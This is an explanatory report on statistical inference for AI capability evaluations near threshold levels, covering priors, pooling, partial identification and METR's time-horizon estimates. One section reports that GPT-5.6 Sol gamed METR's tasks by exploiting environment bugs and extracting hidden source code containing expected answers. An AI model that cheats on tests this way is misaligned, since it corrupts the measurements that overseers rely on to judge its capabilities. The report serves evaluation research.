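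Credible intervals can hide how wide a range of values the data allow. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) compares them with frequentist confidence sets, which must contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. In large samples, the narrowest Bayesian credible sets leave out some of the values the data allow, while confidence sets extend slightly beyond them.

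Suppose levels 2 and 3 have identical pass rates and an evaluator has prior odds of 30:1 against level 3. After a long test with about half the tasks passed, level 3 has a probability of 3%, so the 95% credible set contains only level 2. A reader could easily conclude that the test had excluded level 3, but no result could have counted against level 3 relative to level 2. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the values that the data allow, and information about the prior within that range, alongside the credible set.

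### Pooling related models

Evaluators can base a prior on the results of related models instead of choosing it themselves. They treat the abilities of a family of models as draws from one distribution, estimate its average and spread, and use it as the prior for each member. This is called pooling, and it pulls each model's estimate towards the family average. If both the prior and the uncertainty in the model's own results are roughly normal, then

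pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × family average

w = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

where s is the standard error of the model's own estimate and t is the spread of abilities in the family.

A model with 11 passes in 20 has an estimated ability of 0.20 based on its own results alone, with a standard error of 0.45. If related models have an average ability of −0.5 and a spread of 0.3, the model's own results get a weight of only 31%, and the pooled estimate is −0.28. Pooling therefore moves the estimate from slightly above level 3 to below level 2. If the spread were 1, the weight would be 83% and the pooled estimate 0.08, about halfway between the two levels.

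Pooling works best when the new model resembles the earlier ones. If it was trained in a new way, evaluators have to judge which earlier models are related to it, and the estimate depends on that judgement. Pooling it with a family of weaker models would pull the estimate down just when a developer most needs to notice an improvement.

With enough models, the results can also show how common each level is. In a latent-class model, each level is a class with its own pass rates. Cui and Xu treat this as the case where ability takes a finite number of values. Suppose every model is at level 2 or 3. If a quarter are at level 3, the models will pass 10.2 of 20 tasks on average, compared with 10.6 if three quarters are. The average over a thousand models has a standard error of about 0.07, small enough to tell these two cases apart. With 20 models, the standard error is about 0.5, which is larger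 than the difference. If levels 2 and 3 had identical pass rates, the results could not show the shares, however many models were tested.

Knowing the exact shares would still leave a single model's level uncertain. Zheng, Zhou and Zhu prove in *Beyond Prediction* (2026) that if the most common class has a probability of 0.6 among cases with the same known characteristics, no method that relies only on those characteristics and data from other cases can name the class correctly more than 60% of the time. The model's own results could improve on this, but only very little when the likelihood ratio is near 1.

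### Penalties as priors

Some analysts add a penalty to the likelihood instead of stating a prior. For the model with ten passes, they might choose the ability that maximises

ln L(θ) − λθ²

The penalty stops the estimate from growing without limit, and λ controls the penalty's strength. The estimate is about 1.6 when λ is 1/2 and 3.3 when λ is 1/18. Normal priors with standard deviations of 1 and 3 give the same estimates, because the logarithm of a normal prior with standard deviation s is −θ²/(2s²) plus a constant. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, includes a penalty of this kind in its estimates.

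*Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (Greenland, 2010) uses this equivalence to judge whether a penalty is sensible. Analysts can convert the penalty into the prior it implies and ask whether an informed person could hold that prior. For example, a λ of 1/2 implies 95% confidence, before any testing, that a model's ability is between about −2 and 2, so an analyst who would not accept that statement should not use that penalty.

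Analysts often choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking how well the result predicts the rest. Greenland notes that this is not possible for a quantity the data cannot identify, so the strength has to come from outside knowledge. For the model with ten passes, more tasks of the same difficulty would hardly help to choose λ, because all high abilities predict nearly the same results on them.

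An analysis that leaves out the penalty can still assume a prior. Greenland's example is a survey that asks people whether they were exposed to a health risk. Researchers usually treat the share who say yes as the share who were exposed, which is equivalent to a prior that puts all its probability on zero net error in the answers. Evaluators make the same kind of assumption when they treat a benchmark score as a direct measurement of a dangerous capability, because they assume there is no gap between what the benchmark measures and that capability.

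### The objection to prior-driven estimates

A probability of 27% for level 3 is mostly the evaluator's opinion, because the evaluator said 25% beforehand and the test added two percentage points. If the report gives only the final figure, readers may assume that the 20 tasks produced it. A developer that wants a quick release could also pick a prior that keeps its model below the threshold, and the results would not contradict that choice.

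Giacomini and Kitagawa studied real data on monetary policy. When they restricted only the direction of certain effects, for example by requiring that a rise in interest rates not increase inflation, the usual Bayesian conclusions came largely from the part of the prior that the data could not revise. The prior mattered less when they made stronger assumptions.

The influence of the prior varies even within one field. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies Giacomini and Kitagawa's method to the oil market. For the effects of an oil supply disruption, the intervals that allow any choice of the unrevisable prior were similar to the standard ones, so that choice hardly mattered. Analysts can check in each case whether a result is mostly opinion by changing the prior and seeing how far the answer moves. In the four-level example, the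 answer moves from 0.10 to 0.52.

### Reporting a set of levels

Evaluators who accept the objection can report every level the results allow without choosing one. After 11 passes, they would report levels 2 and 3. Kline and Tamer (2016) point out that, in models where the data determine only a set of possible values for an unknown quantity, that set contains all the information the data hold about it. On this view, anything more specific must come from another source.

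A set of possible values can also be given a probability. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) develops a Bayesian analysis of the set itself, which needs no prior for where the true value lies within it. The equivalent here would be to group levels 2 and 3 and report a probability above 99.9% that the model is in that group. Nearly any reasonable prior would give about the same figure.

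Another option is to report bounds on the probability of each level. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep one prior for whatever the data can revise, allow every possible prior for the rest, and report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities that result. If the lower bound for a claim is 60%, the claim has a posterior probability of at least 60% whichever prior a reader chooses for what the data cannot revise.

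These bounds are useless for deciding between levels 2 and 3. If the two have identical pass rates and the results rule out the other levels, the probability of level 3 can be anything from 0 to 1. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) acknowledge that a set containing every prior may include unrealistic ones, such as one that puts all its probability on an extreme scenario, and they propose a smaller set. In the original example, if everyone accepts that the prior odds against level 3 are between 1:1 and 10:1, the bounds after 11 passes are 0.10 and 0.52. These bounds are more useful, but the evaluators again have to use their judgement about the prior.

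### Conformal sets

LatentCP, a method by Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, produces a set of possible values for the hidden quantity without a prior. It first applies conformal prediction, which uses past cases to construct a range that contains a new observation with a chosen probability. It then keeps the hidden values that would usually produce observations in that range.

Suppose that the scores of earlier models yield a range of 5 to 16 passes, and that a new model's score will be in this range with a probability of at least 95%. To get a set that contains the new model's level at least 90% of the time, evaluators keep each level at which a model would score in the range with a probability of at least

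1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.50

This probability is 0.99 at levels 2 and 3, 0.04 at level 1 and 0.13 at level 4, so the set contains levels 2 and 3. The guarantee holds because scores at the true level fall outside the range at most 5% of the time on average. The probability that they do so can therefore exceed 50% in at most 10% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on simulated data where they knew the hidden values. In one test, a positive value and its negative counterpart produced the same observations. LatentCP reached its target of 90% coverage in all the simulations, while methods that estimated a prior from the population often fell short, for instance by selecting only one of two values that fit the observations equally well. LatentCP's sets were larger than those of a method that was given the true values of past cases.

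For an AI developer, the main weakness is that the set does not use the new model's own results. It depends on earlier models and on what evaluators know about the new model before testing it. In the example, the set would still be levels 2 and 3 if the new model then passed 19 tasks, a score that clearly favours level 4. The 90% guarantee is also an average over many cases, so it may not hold for unusually capable models.

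The method also requires that the probability of each score at each level be known and that past and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Exchangeability is hard to accept for AI models, because newer ones tend to be stronger. LatentCP needs no estimate of how common each level is, but like pooling, it assumes that earlier models are a good guide to the next one.

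### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can answer that a set often fails to settle the decision. A report of "level 2 or 3" is accurate, but safeguards are required only at level 3, and the developer still has to choose whether to add them. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study one way to choose without a prior for what the data leave open, which is to take the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If missing safeguards would do more harm than unnecessary ones, a developer following this rule would add safeguards whenever level 3 was in the set, even with strong grounds for thinking level 3 very unlikely.

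Greenland makes a similar criticism of fixed bounds. Narrow bounds may exclude plausible and perhaps correct values, and widening them can make the result too vague to use. Either way, the bounds ignore that some values inside them are more plausible than others. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) defends the ordinary posterior because it uses the data to find the range of possible values and prior information to distinguish between values within that range. If the prior information is good, ignoring it makes the answer worse.

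Suppose that 1,000 models take the 20-task test, with 750 at level 2 and 250 at level 3. About 164 of them will pass exactly 11 tasks, and 120 of those will be at level 2. Maximum likelihood assigns all 164 to level 3 and is wrong about 73% of them. An evaluator with prior odds of 3:1 against level 3 gives each a 27% probability of being at level 3, which matches the true share. Reporting the set of levels 2 and 3 is correct for all 164, but the developer cannot learn from it that level 2 is almost three times as common among them.

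The same example also supports the objection. If 750 of the models are at level 3 instead, 77% of those with 11 passes are at level 3, and the evaluator who still says 27% is badly wrong. The evaluator could not reliably detect this error from one model's score. The Bayesian answer is better if the prior is roughly right but can be much worse otherwise, so the case for it depends on where the prior came from. A record of similar models whose levels later became clear is evidence from outside the test, but a figure the developer chose without explanation deserves little weight.

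Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest publishing both the standard Bayesian result and the bounds, so that readers can separate what the data contribute from what the prior contributes. For the model with 11 passes, the evaluators could report that the results are consistent with levels 2 and 3 and favour level 3 by a ratio of 1.10. They could then give the probability of level 3 as 0.52, 0.27 or 0.10 for prior odds against it of 1:1, 3:1 or 10:1, and explain which odds they consider best supported.

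## Time-horizon measurements near the limit of the task suite

METR's measurements are the best-documented real case of evaluation results that barely distinguish neighbouring capability levels. METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and by early 2026 the strongest models were passing some of its longest tasks. Its estimates for those models came to depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, a handful of tasks and how METR treated doubtful results. METR publishes its data, so outsiders have been able to check how much these factors matter.

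### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

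The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. A model usually attempts each task six to eight times. METR, in a sensitivity analysis from March 2026, describes the curve that it then fits to the results:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the AI model's chance of passing is 50%, and the slope, β, is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model. This is almost the two-parameter logistic model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR takes each task's difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the AI models' results, and the discrimination, β, varies by AI model instead of by task.

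The same two numbers give the horizon at any other success rate. For 80% it is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two horizons imply a slope of about 0.6.

METR picks the horizon and slope that maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

sum over tasks of w × [S × ln P + (1 − S) × ln(1 − P)]

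S is the share of attempts that the model passed, and each task's weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task.

METR computes the confidence interval with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each new sample. Drawing whole families accounts for the correlation between similar tasks and between repeated attempts at one task. This correlation can be strong. For example, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, never passed another third or so, and had mixed results on the rest.

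### Too few tasks that the model fails

The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. At that length, the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 still gives a 37% chance of passing, so the suite has no tasks long enough that the model would fail nearly all of them. The right-hand end of the curve is extrapolated from shorter tasks.

The tasks do little to constrain the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% bootstrap interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, comments that capability levels in this range are very hard to tell apart. The top of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes this to Opus 4.6 solving some of the hardest tasks, which left METR without a firm upper bound. If a bootstrap sample happens to leave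 out most of the model's failures, the model's score on that sample is close to perfect, and at a perfect score the estimate has no finite value.

The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6's predecessor, Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note that METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

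By a rough calculation, METR would need about 140 independent tasks, each about 17 hours long, to distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. This assumes that the model's slope is known to be 0.6. Tasks of about 17 hours are the most informative, and the model would pass 45% of them if its horizon were 12 hours and 55% if it were 24. Each one adds about 0.022 to the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. METR has about 230 tasks for the whole range from one second to 30 hours. It also has to estimate the slope, which makes the two horizons even harder to tell apart.

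In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

### Why better results can lower the estimate

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. In its sensitivity analysis, METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better than the real ones.

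This happens because two parameters have to describe the whole curve. A steep logistic curve makes failure on a very easy task almost impossible, so when such failures occur, maximum likelihood estimation produces a shallower curve. Under the original fit, which has a slope of about 0.6, a model fails a one-minute task about 2% of the time, compared with less than 0.4% under the altered fit, which has a slope of about 0.9. Each failure on such a task is therefore roughly six times as likely under the original fit.

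A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. The original fit gives Opus 4.6 about a 70% chance of passing a three-hour task. A curve through that point with a slope of 0.6 reaches 50% at about 12 hours, while one with a slope of 0.9 reaches it before 8 hours. In METR's refit the curve could also move up or down, so the 50% horizon fell by less than this. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

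A few failures on tasks that take a person minutes helped set the estimate for tasks that take more than a day's work. Altering the short tasks substantially changed the estimate only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite. A weaker model fails many long tasks, and those failures directly determine the 50% point.

A different curve would avoid some of this. The January note recommends a flexible curve that cannot rise as tasks get longer, but only for suites larger than METR's, which has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

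### The penalty on slopes

Until 3 March 2026, METR's estimates also contained a prior that nobody had meant to include. Its software did not maximise the log-likelihood alone but

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The second term is a penalty equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, so it pulls every slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that a model is as likely to pass a 20-hour task as a one-second task. No informed person believes that, so the penalty would have failed Greenland's test.

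The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow, but its effect on the 50% horizon depended on the model's strength. A strong model passes most of the suite, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks, while a weak model's moves towards shorter ones. A horizon near the middle of the suite barely moves. These shifts would have made progress look a little faster than it was. METR's correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

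METR still has the term in its code, but with C at 100,000 it has no practical effect, so the estimates are in effect maximum likelihood again. They still depend on the slope, which the few long tasks constrain poorly.

### One slope for all models

METR also tried pulling each model's slope towards the average slope instead of zero. It tested this by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the model's other results and predicting the model's success on the left-out family. The predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger, so METR gave every model the same slope, while still estimating each horizon separately. Of all the curves METR tried, the shared-slope curve predicted success on the left-out families best, both by squared error and by likelihood.

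This is complete pooling, in which a model's own slope gets no weight. With about 80 task families, fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The models may still have different slopes, and separate slopes might predict better if METR had ten times as many tasks.

Pooling matters most for the strongest model. The shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, almost a third below the published figure. There is a good case for the lower number, because weaker models have plenty of passes and failures within the suite, so their slopes are easier to estimate. But all the held-out families come from the same suite, so the comparison cannot test the curve beyond 30 hours. A new kind of model might also lose reliability more slowly on long tasks than earlier models, and the shared slope would then hide the difference.

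Several other curves, including METR's standard one, predicted the held-out families nearly equally well. Predictive accuracy within the suite is therefore only a weak reason to choose between horizon estimates that differ by hours.

### Other curves, fewer tasks and uncertain lengths

METR fitted about ten alternatives. Some allow a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, for example by capping the success rate at 99.5%. Others replace the logistic function, reduce the influence of very surprising results or follow the data without a fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable choices, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. Other models' estimates generally changed less.

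Removing tasks that models might have seen in training had a similar effect. Instructions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks. Without those 34, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A developer that required safeguards at a horizon of ten hours would have added them under the first estimate but not the second.

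Almost the entire effect came from RE-Bench, a set of five long, public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 always passed one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and the pass rate on three others rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. These tasks require the model to optimise something, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Contamination does not seem to be the cause. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran its own simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concludes that a small number of tasks can change a time-horizon estimate substantially.

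The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. When most tasks are short, a task that appears to take 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter one that somebody overestimated than a longer one that somebody underestimated. The longest tasks are therefore probably easier than labelled, so a model that passes them gets too much credit.

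One crude correction, treating every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extending that trend backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. The table gives the corrected 50% horizons for Opus 4.6, with the change from the uncorrected figure in brackets.

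| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7h 38m (−36%) | 5h 20m (−26%) |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7h 4m (−37%) | 5h 9m (−26%) |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7h 51m (−6%) | 5h 36m (−3%) |
| Weibull survival curve | 6h 49m (−39%) | 5h 13m (−30%) |

METR estimates that noise in the task lengths might account for 25 to 40% of the time horizon under its standard curve, but it cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%. In individual simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The correction for this noise also depends on METR's model of it.

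After the correction, the four curves agree to within about 15%, while the choice of tasks still changes each result by roughly 25 to 30%. That fits METR's view that the task distribution is the largest source of uncertainty. METR also says that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate within its confidence intervals. Most of the changes do so individually, but the private tasks and the noise correction together lower the estimate to the bottom of the 5.3-to-66-hour interval, and two of the four curves put it slightly below.

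### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the main uncertainty was which attempts counted as passes. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

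| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left several of the informative long tasks with no data.

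Each way of handling attempts in which the model cheated assumes something about what it would have done otherwise. Counting them as failures is right if the model could not have solved the task honestly, but too harsh if it could have but found cheating easier. Discarding them assumes that the model cheated no more often on tasks it would have failed than on tasks it would have passed. Counting them as successes mixes skill at the task with skill at breaking the test. The pass-fail results cannot show which assumption is closest to the truth.

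METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own test left the capability level open, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was probably sensible, since a sudden jump to 270 hours would have been a large break from the trend. But an assessment that relies on the trend is poor protection against a model that breaks it. The benchmark scores also came from OpenAI, which had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

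### Growth curves that fit equally well

Many people use time horizons to forecast progress, which adds another unknown, the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 forum post, reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian item response model. In this model, each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans, and an AI system's ability is a function of its release date.

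The post compares four shapes for that function. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that horizons grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. A quadratic curve allows the growth to accelerate, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fit the past about equally well, with nearly identical calibration and only small differences in a score for predicting left-out results. Their forecasts for when a model's 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years of human work are very different:

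| Shape | One month (average) | 125 years (average) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The author also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date (a "singularity"). The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, so METR's results contained almost no information about it.

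The analysis has weaknesses. The author treated the human times as exact, which makes all the intervals too narrow, and did not test how different priors would change the results. AI coding assistants chose the priors used in the analysis, and the author judged them reasonable.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. He expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. METR had already found that exponential growth fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth in the horizon itself. When the author added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the longer series has a visible bend that no single smooth curve follows well.

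A data science student later fitted a trend that breaks in early 2024 and grows much faster afterwards, accounting for uncertainty in the human completion times. The student also combined this trend with a straight line, weighting each by how well it predicted the data, and the broken trend received 64% of the weight. But the two fitted almost equally well, and the student described the result as a lean towards the broken trend rather than a clear win.

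The choice can change forecasts substantially. According to METR's January note, changing one parameter in the AI Futures project's forecast, which sets how strongly growth accelerates, can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on that parameter.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Kwa and the forum author also disagreed about the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives the term two meanings. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, while the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. It is also more useful for predicting whether a model will complete the next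 task.

The author claimed that METR reported something like the typical horizon and so overstated models' abilities about tenfold. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to all tasks at each length, both hard and easy, which makes its figure closer to the marginal horizon. The author accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition.

The estimates still differed widely. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes under the typical definition and 5 minutes under the marginal one. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model using the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's.

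Barry suspected that his results differed from the forum analysis because of tasks that nobody had timed. The forum author had estimated a single amount of scatter for all tasks, so errors in the guessed times looked like real variation in difficulty. Barry treated the timed and untimed tasks separately. He added that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times. Based on Barry's comment, the student's refit used a larger error for the guessed times, but the results changed little. The forum author concluded that 80% horizons depend strongly on the prior, even with a better treatment of the human times, because one published average per task contains too little information.

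METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The resulting horizons made better predictions in cross-validation than the standard ones.

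In the flat region, tasks of very different lengths are almost equally hard for an AI system. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, so two models whose horizons differ tenfold could be close in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, requires a much larger gain. The horizon is therefore hard to estimate in the flat region too, even though this region is far from the end of the suite.

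### Evidence from outside the suite

Reanalysis can find mistakes such as the penalty, measure how far an estimate depends on an analyst's choices, and show which conclusions are robust. METR argues in its January note that errors in individual horizons hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. The forum analysis supports this for the straight-line trend, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own. But most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in guessing them could distort estimates of the recent acceleration.

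Reanalysis cannot supply results on tasks the suite does not contain. The UK's AI Security Institute faced the same limit in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 passed nearly all of the institute's longest tasks even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, the institute could no longer have calculated reliable horizons. The cap kept the estimates finite, but they then described what the models could do with the cap in place. A developer that wanted to rule out a hazard level would need to know what the models could do without the cap.

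Reanalysis also cannot show whether performance on METR's tasks carries over to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, gives a success rate of about 70% on three-hour tasks. The models, tasks and standards of success all differ, so the figures do not contradict each other. But a 12-hour estimate on one suite does not mean that AI agents can complete half of all 12-hour projects.

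METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have reached time horizons of about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal's figures are second-hand and come without intervals, so they deserve some caution.

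Longer tasks should help because strong models are more likely to fail them, but METR has to estimate more of the human completion times, which makes those times less certain. METR also gave models open-ended tasks. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. This is evidence against a high level of skill at this kind of work, but it can't distinguish between the models because none of them succeeded.

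## Statistical models of benchmark scores and the priors they use

METR estimates an AI model's time horizon from a single suite, so it has little evidence for its estimate once the model passes most of the longest tasks. Other researchers add information such as the scores of reference models, results from related evaluations or dozens of other benchmarks. Their statistical models all need a prior, which can come from the related results or from the analyst. The prior matters most for AI models with few informative scores.

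### Placing a model between reference models

*Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a model's ability is to fall between each pair of neighbouring reference models, instead of estimating that ability as a single number. Six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, divide the scale into seven intervals, including one below the weakest and one above the strongest.

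Each reference model attempted 50 questions ten times each, and its overall pass rate gives its position on the scale. The prior probability of an interval is its width:

P(interval) = upper pass rate − lower pass rate

The scale runs from 0 to 1, so this is a uniform prior over pass rates. For the likelihood, Xiao and colleagues assume that a model in the interval has a probability of passing each question equal to the average of the two neighbouring reference models' probabilities. They then multiply the probabilities of the new model's results across all questions.

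The reference models' pass rates ran from 14% to 82% and were fairly evenly spaced. With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. That interval was still the most probable with 20 questions, but with ten or fewer, no interval reached a probability of 50%. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B and Llama 4 Maverick all averaged near 60% on 20 questions, but the method placed Llama below the other two. It could separate them because it takes account of which questions each model passed. Without an independent measure of the models' true positions, the experiment can't show whether that ranking is right.

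The method works less well when two reference models have nearly equal pass rates. Suppose that the reference models have the pass rates from the four-level example, and that a developer must add safeguards to any new model above the one at 0.54. The new model attempts 20 similar tasks:

| New model's interval | Prior | After 10 passes | After 11 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
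| 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.54 to 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The narrow interval has the highest likelihood for both scores, but its prior probability is so low that it is never the most probable interval. An 11th pass raises the probability that the model needs safeguards from 28% to 60%. Nearly half of this jump comes from the averaging, which treats every model with a pass rate between 0.54 and 0.90 as if its rate were 0.72. With the same uniform prior but the exact likelihood at every pass rate, the probability rises from 36% to 53%.

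If the two middle reference models had identical pass rates, the interval between them would have a prior probability of zero, and no result could raise it. That would be harmless if the models were equally capable, but not if the questions failed to test the skill that separates them. The interval widths are also estimates. A pass rate from 500 attempts can have a standard error of about 0.02, so if two measured pass rates differ by 0.04, the true difference could easily be much smaller or larger.

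Weighting intervals by width avoids one problem with equal weights, because adding a reference model splits an interval without changing its total prior. But the widths depend on the questions, so a harder set would give a different prior. Xiao and colleagues' method treats all pass rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the new model. This assumes a particular distribution of ability, although they argue that their method, unlike item response theory, doesn't need to. Their experiments reduce the number of questions from 50 to 5 but keep the same prior throughout, so they don't test how sensitive the results are to it.

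### Borrowing from related evaluations

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that makes use of the structure of evaluation data. Repeated attempts belong to questions, questions to subdomains such as a particular kind of programming, and subdomains to broader domains. For results that are either passes or failures, the likelihood is binomial, and the chance p of passing follows

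ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

Each X describes a feature of the attempt, such as which model made it or which domain the question came from, and each β is the size of that feature's effect. In the hierarchical version, related effects share a distribution. This sharing, called partial pooling, means that a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another.

Luettgau and colleagues intend the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. By their rule of thumb, the conventional t-test, which compares averages, needs roughly 20 to 30 data points per group, and a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. They also recommend basing decisions about thresholds on probabilities, because a tiny difference in score can change a decision based on point estimates.

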